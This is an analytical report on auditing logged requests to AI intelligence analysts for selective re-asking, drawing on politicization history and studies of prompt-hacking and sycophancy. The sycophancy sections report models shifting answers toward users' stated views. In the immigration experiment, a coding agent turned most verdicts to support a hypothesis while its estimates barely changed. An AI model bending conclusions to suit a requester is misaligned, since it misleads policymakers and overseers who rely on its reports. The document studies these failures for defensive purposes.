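# Auditing patterns of requests to AI intelligence analysts instead of judging the intent of each request

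## What does it mean to audit a pattern of requests instead of judging each one?

In a pattern audit, a reviewer reads many logged requests to an AI system that writes intelligence assessments. The reviewer considers the requests together and looks for anyone who keeps rewording a question until they get an answer they like, then uses only that answer. The reviewer does not judge the motive behind any single request. This distinguishes the audit from two other safeguards, blocking requests that look improper and setting rules for what every answer must contain.

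No intelligence agency appears to have published a test of such an audit, so the case for and against it has to draw on statistics, experiments with language models, the history of politicized intelligence, and audits of other kinds of intelligence queries. The evidence on politicization comes from history and the testimony of people who did intelligence work. There is little evidence about AI inside the agencies beyond officials' speeches and press reports on them.

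### Assessments and the people who ask for them

An intelligence assessment is a judgment that analysts write for policymakers about what is happening or is likely to happen. *AI and Expertise*, which Martin wrote under a pen name for the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence, describes intelligence work as delegation. Policymakers cannot sit in on another government's deliberations, and military planners cannot inspect an enemy's missiles in person, so they rely on an intelligence service to collect the information and interpret it. Julia Curlee's *What They Want to Hear* (2026) treats interpretation as the important part, because a secret is only data until someone explains what it means. Curlee is a former CIA analyst who briefed the vice president from the President's Daily Brief, the most senior product of this kind in the United States.

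The person who asks may choose the question but not the answer. In *The Intelligence Community's Politicization*, Richard Betts says everyone agrees in principle that assessments should not smuggle political opinion into the analysis of facts. His reason for the norm is that much of the value of intelligence lies in telling leaders things they do not want to hear, which frustrates them and sometimes saves them from disaster. Unlike almost every other American intelligence agency, the CIA does not report to a policy department such as Defense or State, so its analysts could traditionally disagree with one without any risk to their careers. Betts thinks that protection now seems to be gone.

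People have long disagreed about how much distance analysts should keep from policymakers. As Curlee tells it, Sherman Kent, who founded modern American analysis, wanted enough distance for analysts to stay objective, while Robert Gates warned decades later that nobody reads analysis that ignores the questions policymakers face. She borrows the intelligence scholar Mark Lowenthal's image of a semipermeable membrane between the two groups. Questions and information pass through freely, so a policymaker may ask a question, even twice. Problems start when a policymaker interferes with the conclusion or an analyst begins to advocate policy.

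### Direct and indirect politicization

Politicization means bending an assessment to fit a political or policy preference, which is close to the definition in Joshua Rovner's doctoral dissertation, *Intelligence-Policy Relations and the Problem of Politicization* (2008). In a later interview, SMU's *Joshua Rovner on Iraq and the Politics of Intelligence*, he said that policymakers sometimes press intelligence chiefs to change their views, and analysts sometimes slant their findings to match their own views. He reserves the term for sharp departures from normal dealings. Intelligence agencies must work closely with policy staff to play any part in policy, so a term that covered every meeting between them would be useless.

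In direct manipulation, a leader steps in to change a specific conclusion, rewarding analysts who go along and threatening those who do not. Curlee also includes appointing chiefs who will deliver the wanted answer. Her historical example is from 1967, when General William Westmoreland cut the estimates of enemy strength in Vietnam over the objections of a CIA analyst, Samuel Adams. She also describes her own experience in Baghdad in 2005, when a general sat down at her laptop, deleted the graph that showed attacks rising, and told her to print the result for his call with the president. Direct manipulation leaves evidence, which makes it the easiest form to recognise and, she suspects, the rarest.

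Indirect pressure involves no order. Rovner describes it as tacit signals about the direction an estimate should take. Curlee writes that it can come through repeated taskings, the choice of questions, and who gets access. Her example is the pressure under Presidents Nixon and Ford to harden judgments about the Soviet strategic arsenal, which went on for years without an explicit directive. She says this form is probably the hardest to prove, because it works by suggestion and analysts who give in can tell themselves they were merely persuaded.

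The other two entries in her typology are cherry-picking and retaliation. Cherry-picking bypasses the analytic process by promoting whatever reporting fits a conclusion already reached. Retaliation punishes the workforce, for instance by revoking security clearances. Curlee is a severe critic of the second Trump administration, in which she served, and her choice of recent cases reflects that. The distinction between direct and indirect pressure does not depend on that criticism, since Rovner made the same distinction almost two decades earlier.

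Rovner asks why a leader would pressure intelligence agencies to change an estimate when ignoring it would be easier. No law makes a president listen to the agencies, most leaders have their own sources of advice, and falsifying an estimate risks a scandal. His answer, which he calls the oversell model, begins with a leader who commits in public to a controversial policy, meets opposition at home, and then needs support that the public will believe. Intelligence agencies hold secret information and presumably have sources nobody else has, so their backing persuades people in a way no other backing does. Ignoring the estimate would not secure that backing, so the leader presses the agencies to change it.

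Rovner checked the model against three pairs of episodes: the Johnson administration's treatment of Vietnam intelligence at two different times, Nixon's and Ford's treatment of intelligence on Soviet weapons, and the American and British governments' treatment of intelligence before the Iraq war. Domestic politics explained the pattern better than organisational or personality explanations did. Six episodes chosen for comparison can support a mechanism but can't show how often officials behave this way.

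The model also explains why a requester under political pressure will find hedged answers useless. People who want to win an argument with intelligence "cannot abide estimates that are hedging or inconclusive", Rovner told SMU. An estimate of 20% is a hedge, and someone who has already announced the policy wants a different answer.

### How far AI has come into the work

An AI analyst here means a language-model system that drafts or delivers assessments in answer to questions. The CIA has parts of such a system. On 9 April 2026 its deputy director, Michael Ellis, said in a speech that the agency had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* reports that he also promised AI "coworkers" inside analysts' software, which would help draft key judgments, edit for clarity, and compare drafts against tradecraft standards,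 the profession's rules for sound analysis. The agency had run more than 300 AI projects the year before, and Ellis expected officers to manage teams of AI agents within a decade. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) reports that he expected coworkers in all of the agency's analytic platforms within two years.

Accounts of that first report conflict. Semafor says no human took part, and The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*, citing Politico, describes the report as fully autonomous. SCSP's *AI+Intelligence Summit*, a summary by the think tank that hosted the speech, calls the report "AI-assisted". That fits better with Ellis's remark that AI would not do analysts' thinking for them, though he was talking about the coworkers, not the report. The difference matters because a person who drafts with AI's help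 may notice that the same question has come up again.

Later statements are similar but add little detail. In *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon Web Services Summit*, CIA director John Ratcliffe (2026) said on 30 June that widespread adoption of AI was transforming the agency. He said the CIA would take "smart risks" and correct course as it went, and that only people could decide which path to follow. He did not say how anyone would supervise the questions people put to the new tools. In *Software-Defined Intelligence*, published in the CIA's journal, former senior analyst Schlickenmaier sees generative AI increasing the pressure for radical change in how agencies meet their customers' demands.

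The CIA has not announced an AI analyst that a policy office can question directly. The tools Ellis described are for the agency's own staff, and Wayne McCool, a recently retired CIA executive at the April event, wanted analysts to experiment widely without exposing unrefined output to policymakers, according to SCSP. The problem can still arise without direct access, because an analyst who feels pressure from a policy office can rerun a question as easily as the office could. The requester, meaning whoever puts the question to the AI analyst, can therefore be an official, an office or a human analyst.

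Asking the same question repeatedly affects an AI analyst differently from a human one. A human analyst who gets a question for the fifth time knows it, guesses why, and has a career to worry about. The analyst can also complain to a supervisor or to an ombudsman, an official who can investigate complaints about biased analysis. An AI analyst has no career to threaten, but if it starts each session afresh, it has no record of the four earlier attempts, and another attempt takes the requester only a minute.

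The extra attempts could get the requester the answer they want in two ways. The new wording may favour that answer and the system may go along with it, which researchers call sycophancy. Or the wording may be neutral but the answers may vary, so that a requester who asks often enough gets an unusual one and keeps it. In the second case, nobody has biased any single answer, and the distortion comes entirely from choosing which one to keep.

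Selective re-asking means asking again because the answer was unwelcome, stopping once an answer is welcome, and using only that answer. It falls into two of Curlee's categories, since the repeated tasking is indirect politicization and the choosing is cherry-picking. Rovner does not count cherry-picking as politicization. He puts it under neglect, a separate failing in which policymakers disregard intelligence except where it supports them. An office that re-asks selectively therefore commits both politicization and neglect, and it gets what leaders want according to Rovner's model, a document with the agency's name on it. The document's prose may also help. According to *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026), another article in the CIA's journal, AI-generated assessments sound authoritative and analysts may give them too much weight.

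### One question, five times

Suppose a policy office asks an AI analyst whether a foreign government directs a criminal gang. (The example resembles a question the White House put to American analysts in 2025 about the Venezuelan gang Tren de Aragua, but the office, the requests and the numbers are invented.) The AI analyst answers that this is unlikely, with a probability of about 20%. The office asks four more times that week.

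| Day | What the office asks | Answer | An ordinary reason to ask it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | Whether the government directs the gang | Unlikely, about 20% | The office needs to know |
| Tuesday | The same, taking account of two new reports of meetings between officials and gang members | Unlikely, about 25% | New reporting has come in |
| Wednesday | How likely it is that elements of the government direct the gang | About 40% | The first wording might miss a single ministry acting alone |
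| Thursday | For the strongest case that the government directs the gang, and then a probability | About 45% | Arguing the other side is a standard check on a judgment |
| Friday | For a plain verdict, likely or unlikely, that senior officials can use in a meeting | Likely, about 60% | Busy readers want a short answer |

On Friday afternoon, the office writes in its briefing paper that, according to the AI analyst, the government probably directs the gang. The office leaves out the other four answers.

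Every request in the table could come from a careful official. An official who did not ask again after new reporting arrived would be negligent. Wednesday's wording fixes a real ambiguity, since a government is not one person. Thursday's request is one a good supervisor makes of a confident junior. Friday's demand for a plain verdict can be innocent too. Rovner writes that policymakers tend to be self-confident, action-oriented people who expect unequivocal predictions, whereas analysts regard uncertainty as normal and prefer to say what would make an event more or less likely. He considers some friction between the two natural, so an official who is impatient with "about 45%" may simply be impatient by temperament.

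The same five requests, word for word, could also come from an official who had decided on Monday to get a "likely" by Friday. Unlike the first official, this one would have asked again on Saturday if Friday's answer had been 20%, but it wasn't, so the requests don't show the difference.

Or five people in the office may each have sent one request without knowing about the others, and a sixth may have used the latest answer in the paper because it was the latest. In that case nobody had a bad motive, but the paper misleads its readers just as much, because they see one probability and can't tell that it was the highest of five.

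The 60% figure may still be right, because the new reports may have deserved more weight than the AI analyst first gave them. But the reader of the paper would want to know about the other four answers to judge that, and the paper omits them.

### Three ways to protect the answer

One approach is to judge the intent of each request. The AI analyst, or a person overseeing it, would refuse or report any request that seemed designed to extract a conclusion. This targets the actual wrong and can stop a bad assessment before anyone uses it. But in the gang example, no single request gives evidence of intent. Strict judging would block careful officials along with scheming ones, and each refusal would in effect accuse someone of bad intent.

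Accusations of this sort already do a lot of damage. Betts describes Republicans and Democrats accusing each other of politicization. He judges the Trump administration's abuses to be much greater, but doubts that either side's reading of the evidence will persuade the other. When the CIA withdrew 19 finished assessments, Ratcliffe said they fell short of the impartiality the CIA must uphold, while Curlee counts the withdrawal as part of an attack on honest analysis. People who saw the same public act disagreed about its motive, and a reviewer with only one line of text would have far less evidence to judge by.

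A fixed procedure is a rule on the form of every answer, such as a required probability or alternative explanation, that applies whatever the requester intends. American analysts already work under such rules. According to Curlee, Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets their analytic standards, provides for dissent channels and for footnotes that record alternative views. These rules treat everyone alike, and a checker can test each answer against them without asking who requested it, as in the comparison of drafts with tradecraft standards that Ellis described. But the rules govern answers one at a time. All five answers in the gang example include a probability, and even if they all included an alternative explanation and a note on sources, the office could still pick Friday's. Curlee similarly complains that the directive binds analysts but not the leaders who bury their work.

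A pattern audit reviews a week of requests together. It needs a log of runs, where a run is one submission of a question and the answer it produced. The reviewer puts all runs that ask substantially the same thing into a question group, regardless of their wording or who submitted them, and then compares the group with what the office went on to use. In the example, the reviewer finds five runs with rising probabilities and a paper that cites only the last. The reviewer can report this without commenting on anyone's character, and can ask for a remedy that accuses nobody, which is to print the run count (the number of runs the office made before it used an answer) next to the answer. The careful official should have no trouble signing a statement such as "Likely, about 60%; fifth run, earlier answers 20% to 45%."

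AI also makes the record easier to keep. The reasoning behind a traditional assessment, including the hypotheses the analyst considered and dropped, is mostly lost once the document is finished. The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle* argues that analysts with well-designed AI tools could instead leave a searchable, auditable log of every step.

This method has different kinds of weaknesses from the other two. The audit depends on a complete log and on someone's decision about which requests belong together, such as whether Wednesday's question about "elements of" the government is really the same as Monday's question. A series of answers can rise for honest reasons or by chance. Unless the review is quick, it finds the problem after the meeting. The audit is also worth little if the person who reads the log reports to the office that made the requests.

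The log of requests is also worth stealing. IBTimes UK's *CIA Hack Linked to AI Tool the FBI Warned About* reports that attackers got into an unclassified research system used by analysts at the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. Security specialists warned that the analysts' searches could show an adversary which governments and military developments the United States was watching, and what it was missing. Those analysts had been studying public material. An adversary would learn much more from a full record of what policy offices ask an AI analyst, including every wording they tried.

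## How far can asking again move an AI analyst's answer?

Logging requests has drawbacks, so it is worthwhile only if requesters can gain something by asking again. How much they can gain depends on why the answer changes. It can change because of chance, sycophancy, or a neutral rewording, since two wordings that mean the same thing to a person can get different answers from a model. A requester who asks five times can benefit from all three without knowing which one changed the answer, but they need different remedies.

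The measurements come from experiments in which language models analysed survey data, labelled texts or gave personal advice. None used a military or intelligence question, so the percentages give an idea of what can happen but are not error rates for intelligence estimates.

### Chance differences between identical runs

A language model writes by giving every possible next word a probability and then drawing one. A setting called temperature controls how often it draws an unlikely word. One different word near the start can change the argument in the rest of the answer, so two runs of the same request may reach different conclusions.

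Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, measured how often an AI agent's conclusion changes when it is given the same hard research question again. They gave international survey data to two agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and asked them to test whether more immigration reduces public support for social policy. Each agent did the whole analysis 20 times from the same instructions, with no memory of earlier runs. In most runs, the agents concluded that the data did not support the hypothesis, but Claude Code found support in 2 of its 20 runs and Codex in 3.

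Human researchers' conclusions vary too. Of 72 teams that had worked on the same data, 8 declared support. An official who wanted that verdict could have commissioned ten teams and hidden nine of the reports, but that would have been slow, expensive and hard to keep quiet. With an agent, the official only has to submit the same request ten times.

Suppose each run has probability p of giving the wanted answer, and the runs are independent. One run misses with probability 1 − p, and all n runs miss with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one run gives the wanted answer is therefore

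1 − (1 − p)^n.

At Claude Code's rate of 10%, ten runs have about a 65% chance of producing at least one welcome answer. At Codex's rate of 15%, the chance is about 80%. A requester who stops at the first welcome answer needs ten runs on average at the 10% rate, and has a better than even chance of getting one by the seventh.

Twenty runs are a small sample for estimating p, though. The 95% confidence interval for 2 successes out of 20 is about 3% to 30%, which puts the chance of at least one success in ten runs between 25% and 97%. An agency that wanted its own estimate would have to repeat each test question far more than 20 times.

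Often the requester wants a higher number rather than a yes. Suppose the answers to the gang question average 20% over repeated runs, with a standard deviation of 8 points and a roughly normal (bell-shaped) spread. The highest of 20 answers would then be, on average, about 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, or about 35%.

| Runs | Chance of at least one wanted answer, if p = 0.1 | Highest estimate, on average, if the mean is 20% and the standard deviation 8 points |
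|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 20% |
| 5 | 41% | 29% |
| 10 | 65% | 32% |
| 20 | 88% | 35% |
| 50 | over 99% | 38% |

The highest estimate rises quickly over the first few runs and then levels off, with going from 10 runs to 20 adding less than 3 points. A run would have to be 3.75 standard deviations above the average to pass 50%, where "unlikely" turns into "likely", and that happens about once in 11,000 runs. The normal curve isn't reliable that far out, but such a run should still be very rare. Chance can turn 20% into 35%, which may be enough to change how a paper reads. It is very unlikely to produce the 60% that the office in the gang example got on Friday, so most of that rise must have come from something else.

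Setting the model's temperature to zero reduces this variation. The model then picks the most likely word every time and gives the same answer, or nearly the same, to the same request, so a requester can't get a much different answer by resubmitting the question. This doesn't make the answer more accurate, because it may not be close to the average of the answers the model would otherwise give. A better remedy is to run every question 20 times and report the average. If single answers have a standard deviation of 8 points, the average of 20 has a standard deviation of only about 1.8, so a requester gains very little by repeating all 20 runs. Neither remedy prevents a requester from changing the answer by rewording the question.

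### Rewording the question

Scientists have long known a version of this problem as p-hacking, which means trying one analysis after another until a result is statistically significant, then reporting only that one. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) cites Brian Wansink's food laboratory at Cornell, whose findings about plate sizes and appetite influenced public policy. Investigators found that the laboratory had often sliced and reanalysed its data until significant effects appeared, and journals retracted 18 of its papers.

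A researcher who uses a language model can seek a different result by changing the prompt instead of the data. This worry goes back at least to a 2023 remark by the economist John Horton. *Prompt-Hacking* (Kosch and Feger, 2025) compares the practice with p-hacking and coins the term PARKing, short for "Prompt Adjustments to Reach Known Outcomes". The term describes the office in the gang example well. *Prompt-Hacking* is an opinion paper with no experiment, and its advice on using language models for most data analysis is "just don't do it". An intelligence agency that has already begun to use them will not follow that advice. The paper also suggests that researchers record the complete history of their prompts, which is easier to adopt because a log of runs would do it automatically.

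In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) collected 37 labelling tasks from published social science, such as deciding whether a sentence in a British party manifesto leans to the economic right. They had 18 models label the texts, using five to seven prompts per task and a temperature of zero. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses, for instance that Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. They tested each hypothesis once with human labels, which they treated as the truth, and again with each set of model labels.

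The study measures both risk and feasibility. Risk is the chance that a researcher who picks one reasonable model and prompt reaches a wrong conclusion, and it was about 31% for the best models. Feasibility is the share of hypotheses for which at least one combination of model and prompt gives a particular wrong conclusion. Where no real effect existed, some combination produced a statistically significant one for 94.4% of the hypotheses. Where an effect did exist, some combination hid it in 98.1% of cases and reversed its direction in 68.3%. Risk is the relevant figure for an honest analyst, and feasibility is the relevant one for someone who chooses among answers.

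Feasibility was this high partly because a dishonest researcher could switch among 18 models, several of them small and weak. With only the seven best models, feasibility for invented effects fell from 94.4% to 69.7%. An official with a single approved system would have even fewer ways to change the answer.

Baumann and colleagues found that the style of the prompt (brief or detailed, with or without examples) had little average effect on the risk of a wrong conclusion, accounting for less than 1% of the variation they could explain. Wording can still matter to a selective requester, who needs only one version that works on one question. The closeness of the evidence to the borderline mattered much more than prompt style. Where the human labels put a result just short of significance, the risk of a false positive was close to 70%. If the same holds for intelligence questions, the answers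 to close calls are the easiest to move, and a policy office also has the most reason to push on those questions.

The same data test the formula's assumption that attempts are independent. For the seven best models, a single combination of model and prompt produced a false effect about 27% of the time on average. With at least five prompts per model, that makes 35 or more attempts. If they were independent, at least one would almost always produce a false effect. The actual figure was 69.7%, which is what three or four independent attempts would give. The attempts aren't independent because some hypotheses yield a false effect with almost any wording, while others yield none with any wording tried.

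An AI analyst's questions would differ in the same way. If p is 20% for half of an office's questions and zero for the rest, the average is still 10%, but ten runs get the wanted answer at least once on 45% of the questions instead of 65%. Shared errors also mean that asking again moves numerical estimates less, because runs that draw on the same documents make some of the same mistakes. If half the variance in the gang example comes from errors that all the runs share, the highest of 20 estimates averages about 31% instead of 35%.

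Dependence between runs can also help the requester. The formula describes someone who repeats a request without learning from the answers. A person who reads each answer learns which phrases changed it and keeps them, so p may rise from one attempt to the next. Within a single conversation, the model also responds to its own earlier answers and the user's reactions.

A system could reduce the effect of wording by rewriting every request in a standard neutral form before answering it. Paraphrases would then become the same question and get the same answer. But the requester would still choose what to ask. In the gang example, a neutral version of Wednesday's question would still have to include the words "elements of the government", because they change its meaning.

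### Committing to a wording before the model exists

Researchers guard against p-hacking by preregistering, which means recording their plan of analysis before the data exist. Preregistration gives little protection when a language model is already available, because a researcher can try every wording in private and then preregister the one that gave the preferred result. Thomas and colleagues propose preregistering for a model that has not been released yet, so that nobody can test wordings on it beforehand. The researcher records the exact prompt, the settings and the kinds of future model that qualify, then runs the analysis on the first such model to appear.

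The team tested the idea on two tasks where they knew there was nothing to find. In one, models sorted 100 peer reviews from 2020 into human-written and AI-written. The reviews predate public chatbots, so the correct share of AI-written reviews is zero. In the other, models compared 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and picked the day with fewer calories, which is the second day about half the time. The team ran 20 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI in 11 configurations of prompt, format and settings. They counted a hack whenever a model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written or picked the second day in at least 53% of the pairs.

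Some seemingly trivial changes made a difference. With the plain prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled none of the reviews as AI-written when it received them one at a time, but 13% when it received them in batches of ten. Another configuration told the model to consider the evidence for the label that the dishonest researcher wanted, much as Thursday's request in the gang example asked for the strongest case that the government directs the gang. This configuration produced a hack in only 3 of the 19 models with usable answers on the reviews, and in 1 of 17 on the diaries.

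Most hacks failed on the next model released: 17 of the 23 on the reviews (73.9%) and 32 of the 44 on the diaries (72.7%). The team then followed its own protocol, preregistering everything on 25 March 2026, six days before xAI released Grok 4.20. Of the seven configurations that had hacked the previous model, only one hacked Grok 4.20. A researcher who deliberately chose the most promising configuration still failed at least 60% of the time. When the team planted real effects in the diary data, the next model found them about as often as a repeat with the same model did, so the protocol doesn't seem to stop hacks by hiding all effects.

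The threshold for a hack was low, however. With 100 pairs of diaries, coin tosses would reach 53% about three times in ten, and Thomas and colleagues note that statistical significance would begin at 59%. Their published results can also be used to check whether a configuration that hacked one model tended to hack the next, which bears on selective re-asking. On the diaries, 44 of the 184 usable combinations of model and configuration were hacks, or 24%. A configuration that had just hacked one model hacked the next 27% of the time, so its earlier success was almost no help in predicting the next result. On the reviews the figures were 12% and 26%, which suggests that some configurations keep some of their effect from one model to the next, although the counts are small.

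If most hacks are luck, the protocol works mainly because it allows one attempt instead of many. This lowers the researcher's chance of a hack from 1 − (1 − p)^n to p, where p is the chance that a single attempt succeeds and n is the number of attempts. The paper also attributes the protocol's effect to the commitment rather than the newness of the model. Four of the six models released after preregistration still had at least one configuration that hacked them, and a researcher free to search would have found it.

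A policy office usually can't wait for a new model. The median wait in the study was about ten days, and the office in the gang example had a meeting on Friday. The office could still write down its wording before seeing any answer and then accept the result. If an answer is surprising, someone could also give the same wording to a second model. In two tasks with one-word answers, most hacks failed a test of that kind, but the result might differ for a written assessment.

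### Hints and pushback

Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, complain that researchers use the word "sycophancy" for everything from agreeing with a false claim to praising the user too much. For an AI analyst, the important case is an estimate that changes because the user has shown a preference. Most studies measure more than that, so their figures can't be applied directly to this case.

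In *Ask Don't Tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute tested how much a model's answer depends on the form of the user's message. They took 40 debatable yes-or-no questions about hobbies, relationships, mental health and medicine, and rewrote each in ten versions that were not questions. Some were plain statements, some opened with "I believe" or "I am convinced", and some attributed the view to "the user". Half of the versions denied the claim. Three models (GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5) answered every version ten times, and two models graded each answer from 0 to 15 for flattery, excessive agreement and similar faults.

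Answers to questions showed almost no sycophancy. When the same content was not phrased as a question, scores were 24 percentage points higher, and they rose with the user's certainty, from statements to beliefs to convictions. They were also higher for "I believe" than for "the user believes". The sycophancy was not extreme, with a median score of 1 and no answer above 11.

Of the remedies the team then tried, the best was to have one model rewrite the user's input as a question and a second model answer it. The next best was to have a single model do both steps. Both worked better than telling the model to answer "without being sycophantic", though that also helped. The experiment covered single exchanges with artificial prompts on personal subjects. It graded the tone and agreeableness of answers and did not measure whether a probability moved.

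Rewriting requests as questions would change little in the gang example, because none of the office's five requests stated a belief and most were already questions. Some questions also carry an opinion, such as "The government directs the gang, right?" *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) examines how tags like "right?" affect 106 models. Prompts in sycophancy tests tend to be blunter than anything a careful official would type. In one used for *SyPS* (2026), the user writes that they really need to hear that their view is reasonable.

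A requester can also argue with the answer. *TRUTH DECAY* (2025) sets out a way to measure the effect. The user challenges the model's first answer over several rounds, and after each round the researchers record whether the answer has changed and whether it is still correct. Dubois and colleagues cite Kim and Khashabi's finding that models readily change their answers when a user rebuts them, particularly when the rebuttal is phrased casually or includes a detailed but flawed justification.

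A popular guide to the research, *It agrees because you pushed back*, quotes a reversal rate of 14.66% from SycEval, a 2025 study. It also reports that users caused the most reversals from right to wrong when they cited sources or stated their objections in advance. In intelligence work, diligent officials cite new reports, as the office did on Tuesday. If stating an objection first works, starting every run in a fresh session won't remove the problem, because the requester can put the objection in the opening message.

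The rate of sycophancy in ordinary use depends on the subject. Willison (2026) quotes an Anthropic study in which an automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9% of conversations where people asked Claude for personal guidance. The rate was 25% for relationships and 38% for spirituality. Dubois and colleagues likewise found less sycophancy on medical questions than on hobbies, and suspect that developers have put stronger safeguards on high-stakes subjects. Intelligence questions might benefit from the same safeguards, but these studies didn't include any.

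Training can reduce a model's tendency to agree with users. In *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023), Google's PaLM models agreed with users even about plainly wrong sums, and larger models were more inclined to echo users' opinions on questions with no correct answer. Further training on artificial examples made the models repeat the user's view less often. Among the three models that Dubois and colleagues tested, the newer two scored well below GPT-4o for sycophancy. However, *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) separates an analyst's ability to find the truth from its resistance to influences other than the evidence, and training could improve the first without the second.

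The immigration experiment supports that distinction with more recent systems. Alizadeh and colleagues repeated it with a new opening line telling the agent it was a social scientist who believed immigration strongly reduces support for social policy. With this hint, Claude Code's verdicts of support rose from 2 in 20 to 5 in 20 and Codex's from 3 to 4, changes that could be due to chance. The researchers then explicitly asked the agents to explore defensible approaches and "select the results that most closely align with the hypothesis". Codex's verdicts of support rose only to 5 in 20, but Claude Code's rose to 18.

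Claude Code's statistical estimates barely changed, while the share of its verdicts supporting the hypothesis rose from 10% to 90%. The share of estimates that significantly favoured the hypothesis rose from about 19% to 26%, which is within the range of chance. Anyone who checked only the estimates would have missed the change in verdicts. The researchers attribute that change mainly to plans that set no rule for reaching a verdict. By their own counts, though, at least six of the eight plans that did state a rule also ended in support, so stating a rule gave little protection.

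This experiment should make officials wary of requests like Friday's in the gang example, which asked for a plain verdict that senior people can use. People can disagree about which word best sums up a probability of 45%, and an agent under instruction may choose the one that suits the requester. It is less clear how explicit the instruction has to be. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues, 2026), a separate study of the same two products, reports that even subtle framing could nudge agents into searching for analyses that confirm a hypothesis.

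### Rewording and repetition together

A requester can combine all of these methods, which is more effective than using any one alone. In the gang example, the answers average 20% with a standard deviation of 8 points. If the office only repeated the question, it would need thousands of runs to have much chance of an answer above 50%. But if Wednesday's wording raises the average to 40% without changing the spread, about one run in ten comes out above 50%, and ten runs give the office a 67% chance of at least one "likely".

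Averaging 20 runs of every question would prevent that last step, because the answer to Wednesday's question would stay near 40% however often the office asked it. But the rise from 20% to 40% would remain. That rise might come from sycophancy or an accident of phrasing, or 40% might be the correct answer to a better question. Neither the office nor a reviewer can tell which by changing the model's settings.

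## When is asking again legitimate?

A policy office may repeat a question for good or bad reasons, and officials argued about the difference long before AI. Two American disputes illustrate it. In 2002 and 2003, officials repeatedly pressed analysts about Iraq, and in 2025 an official told analysts to "rethink" an assessment of a Venezuelan gang. Nobody had a full log of the questions in either dispute, and the evidence comes from official inquiries, leaked emails and participants' accounts.

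### Iraq, 2002–03

In July 2004 the Senate Intelligence Committee published a report on the intelligence that preceded the invasion of Iraq. The agencies had been badly wrong about Iraq's chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. But the committee found no evidence that officials had tried to coerce, influence or pressure analysts to change their judgments, according to PBS NewsHour's *Panel Criticizes CIA for Incorrect Iraq Intelligence* (2004). Senator Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat, voted for the report but thought its definition of pressure was too narrow. He told reporters that the CIA's ombudsman had described the "hammering" on analysts as greater than any he had seen in 32 years of service.

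Senator Pat Roberts, the Republican chairman, replied on television that the questioning had helped. Officials had asked repeatedly about Iraq's links to terrorists, and there "we got a pretty good product", he said, as quoted in a Washington Times column (2004). He said the problems came on weapons, where officials had seldom repeated their questions. The two senators agreed that officials had asked repeatedly but disagreed about whether this was abuse or diligence.

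Much of the pressure analysts described concerned al-Qaeda. The Los Angeles Times' *Question of Pressure Splits Panel* reports that officials, especially in the Defense Department, repeatedly sent analysts back to old reports to look for connections with Saddam Hussein they might have overlooked. In August 2002, staff from the office of Doug Feith, a senior Pentagon policy official, attended an analysts' meeting, where they criticised the CIA for not finding a link and presented evidence they said it had ignored. The committee's Democrats called this clear evidence of politicization. But no analyst told the committee they had changed a conclusion because of political pressure, and many said the pressure only made sure they missed nothing.

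The CIA's director had also hired a team of former senior intelligence officers, led by Richard Kerr, to review the work on Iraq. In *Issues for the US Intelligence Community*, Kerr, Wolfe and colleagues (2005) describe a "constant stream of questions" about al-Qaeda, which led analysts to search exhaustively and repeatedly for links between Saddam and the group. The analysts still held that the two had no operational or collaborative relationship. The team thought serious issues almost always bring serious pressure, and left open whether the pressure had harmed the analysis. Kerr had earlier told the Los Angeles Times (2004) that he found no evidence of analysts shading their estimates to support the administration. As retired insiders, the team may have been too ready to see pressure as normal, although they criticized the analysis itself harshly.

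Their review gives Roberts only partial support. The analysts reached the same conclusion about al-Qaeda however often officials asked, so the questions may have made that conclusion better founded without making it more correct. The weapons analysis also had faults unrelated to how often anyone asked. It relied heavily on information from before late 1998, and some reports described the same source in different ways, so analysts thought they had more confirmation than they did. But Kerr and colleagues considered the most important fault to be the uncritical acceptance of old assumptions, which a persistent questioner might have exposed. They doubted that even exposing it would have changed judgments held so firmly for so long.

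Roberts's comparison is also awkward for his own side. If he was right about where the questions fell, officials pressed hardest on the subject where the analysts' answer was unwelcome and pressed little where it suited them. But the evidence is mixed. According to the Washington Times column, Vice President Dick Cheney visited the CIA five to eight times and asked probing questions about weapons without pushing for a conclusion. Kerr and colleagues describe intense demand on both subjects. A count of the questions would have helped to settle where officials pressed hardest.

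Checking only the unwelcome answers biases a body of work even when every check is honest. Suppose analysts answer 100 questions and make 20 mistakes, 10 in favour of the policy and 10 against it. A second look catches half the mistakes it examines and adds no new ones. If officials request a second look only at unwelcome answers, they remove 5 of the mistakes against the policy and none of those in its favour. The total falls to 15, so the officials can truthfully say that their requests improved the work. But 10 of the remaining mistakes favour the policy and only 5 go against it. A second look at every answer would have left 5 of each.

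Paul Pillar, formerly the national intelligence officer for the Near East and South Asia, thought the inquiries had asked analysts the wrong question. In the Council on Foreign Relations event transcript *Intelligence, Policy, and the War in Iraq*, he says they in effect asked analysts whether anyone had twisted their arms, and unsurprisingly heard "no". He thinks politicization is usually subtler. A series of politically inspired questions draws analysts towards one angle, or a manager lets a welcome draft through review more easily than an unwelcome one. In an interview excerpted in Truthdig's *CIA Veteran*, he describes the work on al-Qaeda as research in support of a particular argument. Open questions would have been how Iraq might threaten the United States, or who was supporting al-Qaeda.

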